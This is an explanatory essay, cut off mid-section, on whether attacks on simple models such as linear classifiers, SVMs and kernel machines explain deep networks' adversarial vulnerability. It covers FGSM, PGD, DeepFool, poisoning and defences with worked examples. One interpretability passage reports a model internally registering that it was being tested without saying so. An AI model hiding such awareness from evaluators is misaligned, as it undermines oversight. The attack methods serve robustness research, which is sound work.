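# Can attacks on simple learning models explain the adversarial vulnerability of deep networks?

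## Why study simple models to understand deep networks

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs on a large set of examples are nearly right. Deep networks do very well on ordinary images and speech, but an attacker can usually make one mislabel an image by altering the image slightly. A small change to data, chosen to make a learned model give a wrong or different output, is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers have disputed for more than a decade why deep networks are so vulnerable to these changes, and some look for the answer in models simple enough to solve with pencil and paper.

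Attackers had already fooled other learning algorithms (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*) when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported attacks on deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They found one for every image they tried, on every network. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made a small network misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

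### Measuring and making an attack

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring it. For example, consider the perturbation r = (0.3, −0.4, 0) over three pixels. Its L0 norm, the number of pixels changed, is 2. Its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.7. Its L2 norm, the ordinary length, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its L∞ or max norm, the largest absolute change, is 0.4. The choice of norm matters when inputs have many coordinates. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in the max norm but 2.8 in the L2 norm. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm. With ε = 0.1 in the max norm, a pixel at 0.50 may end anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60, and every other pixel may also change by up to 0.1.

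A test-time attack changes the input to a trained model. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches between answers, is the line 2x₁ = x₂. The input (0.5, 0.8) scores 0.2, so the classifier answers "yes". Moving each coordinate by 0.1, to (0.4, 0.9), lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the answer to "no".

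Poisoning, or a training-time attack, changes the data a model learns from but not the inputs it later receives. Suppose a classifier sets its threshold halfway between the averages of two groups of training points, (1, 2, 3) and (7, 8, 9). The threshold is 5, so a new point at 5.2 falls in the upper group. If an attacker adds 1 to each upper training point, the threshold moves to 5.5 and the same new point falls in the lower group.

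How does an attacker find the right direction? The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every coordinate by ε in that direction:

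η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

In the example with score 2x₁ − x₂ and correct answer "yes", the loss rises when x₁ falls and x₂ rises, so the signs are (−1, +1) and a budget of 0.1 moves the input to (0.4, 0.9). No other perturbation within the budget increases this classifier's loss more. Balda and colleagues show that if one replaces the loss with its straight-line approximation, FGSM is the closed-form solution for the best perturbation under a max-norm budget, meaning that it gives the optimum without iterative search.

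A single long step can miss an adversarial example when the loss is curved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small gradient steps and pulls back any step that would leave the budget. Suppose the score along one coordinate is (x − 0.5)² − 0.1 and the classifier errs where the score is negative. The input is at x = 0 and the budget is 1. FGSM jumps to x = 1, where the score is 0.15, the same as at the start. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches x = 0.2 after two steps, where the score is −0.01, so the attack succeeds.

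The obvious defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs so that it classifies them correctly. In the two-coordinate example, changing the weights from (2, −1) to (2, −0.5) gives the attacked point (0.4, 0.9) a score of 0.35, which is a "yes" again. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the loss on clean inputs and the loss on FGSM inputs equal weight throughout training.

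Robust accuracy measures how well a defence works. It is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. If a model gets nine of ten inputs right and FGSM makes it misclassify four of those, robust accuracy is 50%. If PGD then makes it misclassify two more, robust accuracy is 30%. The figure can only fall as attacks improve, and it has often fallen sharply. Balda and colleagues cite later attacks that defeated seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, all of them supposedly secure against an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

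### The argument from complexity

Much of the research on attacks consists of building stronger ones, but Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, study how attacks work. They reason that most attacks are hard to interpret because most learning models have a complicated structure, so they ask whether an attack on a simple model can be understood. The model they choose is convex clustering, a method that sorts points into groups and whose training problem has exactly one solution.

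The three steps concern only the simple model. To draw conclusions about deep networks, one must also assume that the mechanism found in the simple model is at work in them, which the three steps do not establish. A second gap is that the attacks Zheng and Li cite as motivation are mostly test-time attacks on classifiers, whereas the perturbation they analyse changes the training data. The two coincide in clustering, because the points to sort are themselves the training data, but they are different problems for a deep classifier.

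Zheng and Li locate the difficulty with deep models in a remark about convolutional networks, the standard design for images. For such a network, they write, it is usually hard to write down an explicit training objective and the decision function that results from it. Taken literally this is wrong. Szegedy and colleagues write a whole network in one line,

φ(x) = φ_K(φ_{K−1}(… φ₁(x; W₁) …; W_{K−1}); W_K),

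where each φ_k is a layer and W_k its weights. A typical layer computes max(0, W_k x + b_k), and a convolutional layer has the same form, with a W_k that repeats small filters across the image. The usual training objective is the sum, over all training images, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The decision function picks the most probable label. The expression is long, but every part of it is explicit, and training depends on that: the algorithm that computes the gradients applies the chain rule to exactly this formula.

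Deep networks have neither a unique minimiser of the training objective nor a formula for one. A network with two weights, w and a, is enough to show the problem. Suppose its output is a·max(0, wx) and its only training example is x = 1, with correct output 1. Every positive pair with aw = 1 has zero loss, including (w, a) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but the average of these two, (1.25, 1.25), gives the output 1.5625 and a squared error of about 0.32. This could not happen in a convex model, where the training loss between any two settings of the weights never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. Every local minimum of a convex model is therefore global, and the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. The zero-loss solutions in this example all compute the same function, but if we add a unit that responds only to negative inputs, the training example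 does not constrain that unit's weight, so two networks with zero loss can give different outputs at x = −1.

The remark is therefore wrong about the objective but right about the practical consequence. Poisoning is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem in which one constraint is that another problem, here training, has been solved. When training has only one solution, that solution is a function of the data, so we can track how it changes as the attacker changes the data. When there are many solutions, the outcome also depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples, so there is no single trained model to track.

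At test time the weights are fixed, so the number of minimisers training had no longer matters, but the shape of the loss as the input varies makes the best attack hard to find. The search that Szegedy and colleagues used would return the exact smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it returns an approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) likewise describes the exact problem as potentially very difficult to solve. When an attack on a deep network fails, there may be no perturbation within the budget that works, or the search may have missed one. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the best attack, so if that attack fails, no perturbation within the budget works. Many simple models also avoid feature learning, the change during training of the internal quantities a network computes from its input. They reweight fixed quantities,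 so an attack can exploit only the weights.

### The case from kernel machines

The strongest general case for simple models comes from outside the study of attacks. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, take up the puzzle that deep networks fit their training data exactly, errors included, and still do well on new data. They compare deep networks with kernel machines. A kernel K(x, z) measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with each training input:

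f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x)

The coefficients α solve a system of linear equations. Take two training inputs with labels 1 and −1, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The coefficients are 2 and −2, and the prediction at the first input is 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches its label. One can also read the model as linear regression on a fixed list of features, which may be very long. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a polynomial kernel on 100 input variables that represents about 10⁸ features but requires computing only one inner product.

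On six real and two synthetic datasets, Belkin and colleagues found that kernel machines trained to zero error also do well on new data, even with many of the labels corrupted. Kernel machines with a Laplacian kernel could fit entirely random labels in about twice the training time needed for the true labels; earlier work had found a factor of about three for deep networks. They concluded that depth is unlikely to play a significant part in a model's ability to fit its training data exactly and still do well on new data. They also proved that most existing theoretical guarantees for kernel machines break down in this regime as the dataset grows. A theory that cannot explain these results in kernel machines is a poor candidate for explaining them in deep networks.

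This is a good argument about generalisation, the performance of a model on new data, but it is less clear whether it extends to attacks. Szegedy and colleagues presented their discovery as evidence that deep networks violate an assumption behind many kernel methods, that inputs very close together get the same answer. There is also a gap that Belkin and colleagues themselves point out. A classical result, the Representer Theorem, ensures that among all functions in the kernel's class that fit the data, the one with the smallest norm has the form given above, with one coefficient for each training point. They know of no analogue for deep networks. Zheng and Li's remark makes the same point less precisely.

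One attempt to connect simple models to deep networks, *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), derives an approximate kernel form for any model trained by gradient descent. But the kernel depends on the path the weights took during training, so it cannot be written down beforehand, and the equivalence does not by itself predict an attack. Kernels fixed in advance match very wide networks more closely, under conditions that need separate treatment.

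### Explaining the deep network directly

The alternative is to study the deep network directly. Interpretability researchers try to identify what the internal parts of a network compute and how the parts combine. For years the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company, aimed for a full understanding of this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change also responds to growing demand for investigations of actual misbehaviour by AI systems, and for ways to monitor models whose written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*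 (2025).

Partial explanations of deep networks have been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal state in words and a third to rebuild that state from the description. The descriptions helped auditors find cases in which a model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

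Some researchers now doubt that deep networks are as tangled as the argument from complexity assumes. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of its neurons (counting strong positive and strong negative responses separately) have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds neurons that are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In tests reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

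If these findings hold up, a model's complexity is weaker evidence that it is hard to interpret than it seemed in 2025. Simple models would still be useful, though. Researchers can know that a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado without knowing how small a change to the input would stop it from responding, or whether a defence would prevent that. For a linear classifier, they can derive numerical answers to such questions.

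### Three kinds of lesson

Studying a simple model can teach us that an attack on deep networks exists, what form and size it has, and which remedy works. One of these lessons can hold for deep networks when another doesn't, so each needs its own test on a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues give an early example of all three.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts from a linear model, in which many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. The paper conjectures that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. As predicted, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fooled both kinds of model. On handwritten digits with a max-norm budget of 0.25, it raised the error of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a deep design of the time, to 89.4%. Some vulnerability is unavoidable in a linear model, because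 its output cannot stay constant around each training point and still give different points different labels. A network with enough hidden units can represent such a function, so its vulnerability depends on which function training finds, and training might be changed to find a less vulnerable one.

Measurements by Szegedy and colleagues suggest that changes of similar size can fool simple and deep models. The average change per pixel needed to make every digit wrong was 0.062 for a linear classifier and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers, although the network made far fewer errors on clean images (1.6% against 7.4%). The match is partly luck, because the linear figure rose to 0.1 and then to 0.14 with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. A figure from a simple model therefore can't be applied to deep networks without stating how the simple model was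 trained.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input coordinate by the sign of the gradient, works on deep networks, but the linear explanation of why it works is less well supported. A network built from max(0, ·) units is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, so one can check whether an image and its attacked version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

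Remedies are the hardest thing to predict from a simple model. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, Goodfellow and colleagues derived the exact effect of adversarial training: it subtracts ε times the L1 norm of the weights from the model's margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class. This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the same norm to the training loss, but only adversarial training helped when both were tried on a deep network. It cut a maxout network's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the test used only this one-step attack. With L1 weight decay on the first layer, at a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε used in adversarial training, the network could not get below 5% error even on its training data. Smaller coefficients let it train but brought no benefit. The algebra for logistic regression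 already gave reason to doubt weight decay. The penalty inside the margin fades once the model is confidently right, but weight decay continues regardless, so it overstates the harm an attacker can do, and it does so even more with several classes or layers.

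## Linear classifiers and the smallest change that flips a decision

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks a class by the sign of the total:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b = w·x + b

A perturbation r changes this score by w·r, whatever the input is. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore compute the best attack exactly.

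### Two closed forms

To bring an input to the decision boundary, w·r must equal −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖ times ‖r‖, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm, and the two are equal only when r is parallel to w. Every perturbation that reaches the boundary is therefore at least |f(x)|/‖w‖ long, and

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

has exactly that length. It is the perpendicular from the input to the boundary.

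Under a max-norm budget of ε, changing coordinate i can shift the score by at most ε|wᵢ|. The best attack is therefore the FGSM step, which changes every coordinate by the full ε and shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The smallest budget that reaches the decision boundary is |f(x)| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The earlier score, 2x₁ − x₂, equals 0.2 at the input (0.5, 0.8). The L2 norm of the weights is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, 2x₁ = x₂, is (−0.08, 0.04), with length 0.089. The absolute weights sum to 3, so the smallest perturbation in the max norm is about (−0.067, 0.067). In both cases, going any further in the same direction changes the decision.

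A linear classifier with more than two classes has one score per class. The same formulas apply to the difference between the winning score and each other class's score, and the attacker targets the nearest boundary.

### Random noise and the worst case

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight is 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or eight grey levels (steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file). The worst-case perturbation shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes cancel and the score typically shifts by only about 0.017.

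The gap comes from how the terms add. In the worst case all n terms have the same sign, so the total grows in proportion to n. With random signs the average total is zero and the variances add, so the typical size of the total grows as √n. The ratio is n/√n = √n, which is about 55 for the 3,072 inputs here and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image with 150,528 inputs. The chance that random signs achieve even half of the worst-case shift on 3,072 inputs is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶.

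In general, the ratio is the L1 norm of the weights divided by their L2 norm. It is largest when the weights are equal, about 0.8√n when they are drawn from a bell curve, and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. A factor of √n also appears when we measure perturbations by their L2 norm, because a random direction in n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w.

This explains why a classifier can label an image correctly under heavy random noise but misclassify it after a much smaller chosen change. It also explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained deep maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. FGSM caused errors on 89.4% of images without noise in training, 86.2% when the training noise moved each pixel up or down by the maximum amount, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly within that limit.

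### The claim that deep networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, whereas the usual explanation before 2014 was their extreme nonlinearity. In a linear classifier with n inputs and an average weight size of m, a perturbation with max norm ε can shift the output by εmn. This shift grows as inputs are added, even though the max norm stays at ε. They also pointed out that designers deliberately make deep networks behave linearly because this makes training easier. For example, max(0, ·) units are linear on each side of zero, and designers tune older sigmoid networks to stay in the range where the sigmoid is almost straight.

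FGSM fooled both kinds of model on handwritten digits, but the maxout network assigned its wrong answers a higher average probability (97.6%) than the linear classifier did (79.3%). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%, with an average probability of 96.6% on its wrong answers.

The most direct evidence comes from a plot in which Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction for one image of a 4 and drew the ten logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. The curves consist of long, nearly straight pieces, and the wrong answer persists over a wide range of ε. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through the input space. The plot is weaker evidence of linearity, because the network tested was a maxout network, which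 is piecewise linear by construction. The small number of bends is still informative, but the plot shows it for only one image.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a far-from-linear model whose response fades in every direction away from a learned centre. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 gave a shallow RBF network an error rate of 55.4% on digits, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. On images of random noise, where any answer with a probability above one half counts as an error, the RBF network made no errors, the linear classifier erred on 59.8% and a maxout network on 98.35%.

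These results fit the linear explanation. But FGSM is the best attack only for a linear model, so some of the RBF network's advantage may come from the attack being poorly suited to it. The RBF network was also not a usable alternative. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, and every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on its training data.

### Three objections

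Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the linear explanation. They first argued that the shift w·r grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score w·x, so the ratio between them need not change. For example, suppose the equal-weight classifier separates dark images from bright ones, with its boundary at an average brightness of 0.5. An image of average brightness 0.6 scores 0.01 × 3,072 × 0.1 ≈ 3.07, so the worst-case shift of 0.96 does not flip it. The smallest change that does has a max norm of 0.1, regardless of the image's size.

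They tested the point on handwritten 3s and 7s. They enlarged the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. An SVM is a classifier trained to keep its boundary well clear of the training points. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was almost the same, 0.16 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, even though the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

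Their next objection is that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They built two classes of 100 × 100 images. In both, the left half is random noise; the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave almost no weight to the pixels in the left half and equal weight to those in the right half. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the SVM's decision boundary, and a person would then also find the image ambiguous.

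Finally, the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on digits are visible and smooth, and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, are invisible and noise-like. In their view, the weakness of a linear model on digits therefore does little to explain the weakness of a deep one on photographs.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes within that part and still lie very close to the images in directions that lead out of it.

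Suppose one class is centred at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), and the data never vary in the second coordinate. A classifier with weights (cos θ, sin θ) labels every data point the same way for any angle θ below 90°. But the distance from a class centre to the boundary is cos θ, which falls from 1 at 0° to 0.17 at 80° and 0.017 at 89°. Measuring accuracy on real data cannot detect this change. The labels also barely change if the data vary slightly in the second coordinate. Tanay and Griffin calculate that with variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the labels. If the class centres differ only in the first coordinate, the same tilt brings them about six times closer to the boundary.

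For a general linear classifier, θ is the angle between w and the line joining the two class averages. In a follow-up, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derived the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative. When the classes are of equal size, it is

d = ½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

where i and j are the class averages. The distance is greatest when θ = 0, which is the case for a classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class average.

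They attribute the tilt to overfitting, which regularisation (a penalty on large weights) limits. The score equals ‖w‖ times the signed distance to the boundary, and an SVM penalises every training point whose score for the correct class is below 1. If regularisation keeps ‖w‖ small, nearly all points score below 1 and contribute to the loss, so the SVM reduces the loss by increasing their average distance from the boundary. That pushes θ towards zero. If ‖w‖ can grow freely, only points on the wrong side contribute to the loss, and the boundary tilts to fit a few hard-to-classify points.

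The experiments followed this pattern. On 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation by six orders of magnitude raised θ from 4° to 83°, which by the formula cuts the average distance about eightfold. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. In the half-black, half-white problem, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM with suitable regularisation tilted by 3° and remained hard to fool. An SVM without it fitted all the training data, tilted by 87°, and could be fooled by barely perceptible perturbations that looked like noise.

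Regularisation gives this protection only if it acts on the pixels themselves. A regularised SVM trained on digits rescaled so that every direction of variation had equal variance reached a test error of 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change its answers. The rescaling had magnified directions in which the digits hardly vary, and the classifier relied on those directions.

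### What a defender of the linear explanation can reply

The objection about dimension holds when each added input is as informative as the old ones, as when an image is enlarged by interpolation and the new pixels largely repeat their neighbours. Suppose instead that each input becomes less informative as inputs are added. Let the inputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 and an average lean of μ towards the correct class. An equal-weight classifier keeps its average score three standard deviations from the boundary if μ = 3 × 0.25/√n, and a max-norm perturbation of size μ cancels that score. This perturbation is 3.5 grey levels with 3,072 inputs and half a grey level with 150,528. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the larger problem can be attacked with a perturbation one-seventh the size. Dimension can therefore matter a great deal, depending on the data,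 and the formula εmn alone is not enough to determine whether it does.

The half-black, half-white images refute Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. The images are still consistent with their weaker claim that a linear model can have adversarial examples.

The argument from appearance is the weakest, because Tanay and Griffin's own unregularised SVM, a linear classifier, produced noise-like, nearly invisible perturbations. How the perturbations look therefore depends on how the model fitted its data. The tilted boundary is itself a linear mechanism, and it explains why |f(x)|/‖w‖ is small. It is better read as a correction to the linear explanation, although Tanay and Griffin presented it as a rival.

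### DeepFool: repeating the linear step

If a deep network were exactly linear around an input, the formula for the shortest perturbation would fool it in one step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into an attack by applying the formula repeatedly. DeepFool replaces the network's score with its straight-line approximation at the current point, jumps to the boundary of the approximation, and starts again from there until the label changes. With two classes, each step is

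rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

which is the linear formula with the gradient in place of w.

Suppose the score is x² − 0.25 and the input is x = 1, so the true boundary is at 0.5. The slope at 1 is 2 and the score is 0.75, so DeepFool's first step moves the input to 0.625. The next two steps reach 0.5125 and 0.5002. These steps are Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. DeepFool then enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary. With several classes, each step goes to the nearest linearised boundary. A max-norm version uses the sign formula instead.

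The table gives the average size of the perturbation as a fraction of the size of the image, both measured in the same norm. For FGSM, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images.

| Network (data) | DeepFool, L2 | FGSM, L2 | DeepFool, max norm | FGSM, max norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected (digits) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
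| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – |

The L2 comparison favors DeepFool because FGSM is designed for the max norm. In the max norm, DeepFool's perturbations are two to three times smaller than FGSM's, partly because FGSM had to use one ε for all images. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, so a linear approximation is evidently a good guide to the boundary's location as long as the attacker keeps correcting it.

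### Where the approximation breaks down

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two convolutional networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same from image to image, which is also relevant to whether one perturbation can fool a network on many inputs.

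Adversarial perturbations concentrate in those few directions. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 most curved shared directions, out of 3,072, and measured the share of a perturbation's length that lay within them. For random noise the share was 0.25, as expected by chance. For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other. The networks also tolerated noise outside these directions much better than noise within them. A deep network is therefore close to linear in most directions, but adversarial perturbations lie disproportionately in the directions where it is not. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* also found this pattern for the FGSM direction.

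In *How Local Is Local Enough?* (November 2026), Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues measured how far the linear approximation holds for seven trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They moved each image gradually in a fixed direction and recorded the distance at which the output first differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%, in size or in direction. In random directions, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. In the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive, at least 90% of images passed the 10% threshold before 0.1 grey levels. The common attack budget of 8/255 is eight grey levels, more than 25 times the largest of these medians.

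Past that point, the linear formula greatly overestimates what an attacker gains by moving in the most sensitive direction. At about one grey level, the squared change in the output was at most 3.2% of the formula's prediction. This error helps explain why PGD can succeed where FGSM fails, which could not happen on a linear model.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also examined DeepFool's first step on four ImageNet classifiers. That step would change every label if the linear prediction were exact, but it changed only 8.5% to 39.4% of them. Most of the failures were near misses, since the median change in the score was 66% to 94% of what the formula predicted. The median step was only 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels long, less than the rounding error in an image file. The boundaries of these classifiers are so close to ordinary images that a step computed from the linear formula nearly reaches them, even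 though the formula is accurate only over short distances.

Training seems to shorten the reach. Before training, the median reach in random directions was 13.2 grey levels for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and 6.9 for a small vision transformer. After training, it was 0.12 and 0.16. Proofs that networks with random weights are locally linear therefore describe a state that training can change greatly.

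### Slope and straightness

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, so robust networks behaved more linearly than ordinary ones. Penalising curvature directly, without adversarial training, made networks about as robust as adversarially trained ones. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if deep networks were vulnerable because they are too linear.

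The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the size of the gradient, so for a given score, a linear function is less robust the steeper its slope. The slope and score determine the distance this formula gives, and linearity determines how accurate the formula is. Goodfellow and colleagues' phrase "too linear" conflates linearity with steepness.

Measurements of adversarially trained encoders support the distinction, with one complication. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the average squared slope of a ResNet-50 fell by a factor of about 1,700 as the adversarial training budget increased, but the linear approximation still failed at about the same distance, 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels. This can be consistent with the fall in curvature, because the point of failure depends on curvature relative to slope and doesn't move if both shrink together. Some of the fall in slope may also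 occur because the encoder produces smaller outputs overall, which would not make any decision safer.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still relies on the older reading. It describes a way of altering images so that networks trained on them learn little of use, and it treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign that a network has become more linear. A steeper slope would produce the same drop, so the test cannot distinguish a steeper network from a more linear one. Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In a small study of clothing images, adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracy had similar loss curves during a PGD attack, and their gradients stayed about equally well aligned from step to step. The number of attack steps each network withstood distinguished them better.

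### Explanations that do not start from linearity

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that this set has about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, while the set of natural images of a class has about 20. They argue that a set extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy.

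The correlation is useful evidence, but high dimension alone cannot be the cause. The classifier of half-black and half-white images also confidently assigns a class to a set that extends in all 10,000 dimensions, and no small perturbation fools the classifier. The distances in the simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid, are also too large. The expected squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises, but a max-norm budget of 8/255 on 3,072 inputs allows a squared distance of only 3.

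In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial vulnerability arises because the usual practice of training all layers together leaves the internal representations fragile. They instead trained networks one layer at a time, pulling examples of the same class together and pushing different classes apart. Accuracy under attack fell more slowly than in a conventionally trained network. The comparison used FGSM and random noise, so it doesn't show how these networks would fare against an iterative attack.

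### Which lessons carry over

Attacks on linear models correctly suggested that many small, coordinated changes to an input would fool deep networks that withstand random noise. They do not show that every such network must be vulnerable, since even a linear classifier is safe on suitable data.

The linear model usually predicts the direction in which a small perturbation changes a network's score, but it is unreliable about the size of the change. Szymkowiak and colleagues checked this with ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that moves each image by 0.357 grey levels along the sign of a gradient. The score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. An attacker can tolerate that error because recomputing the gradient takes little compute. However, the linear formula cannot certify that no perturbation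 within a budget works, because it gives no guarantee where the function is nonlinear.

Of the lessons from linear classifiers, remedies carry over least well to deep networks. Regularisation controls the tilt of a linear boundary, and it gave some help to LeNet, a small network for digits. When Tanay and Griffin raised LeNet's weight decay a thousandfold, test error fell from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the perturbations needed to fool it became larger and easier for a person to interpret. They showed this change in perturbations on one example of each digit, and reported that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear. Training on attacks is also less straightforward than the linear case suggests. Five extra passes over DeepFool examples increased the perturbation needed to fool networks on digits by about 50%, but five passes over FGSM examples sometimes reduced it, probably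 because those perturbations were too large. Penalising curvature worked about as well as adversarial training, but this remedy could not have come from studying linear classifiers, which have no curvature.

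## One perturbation for every input: support vector machines

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single vector added to every input. Its fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label it changes. In *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, Su, Li and Cui (2022) worked out how high that rate can go for a support vector machine (SVM).

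A binary SVM is the linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b that minimises, over training points xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1,

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))

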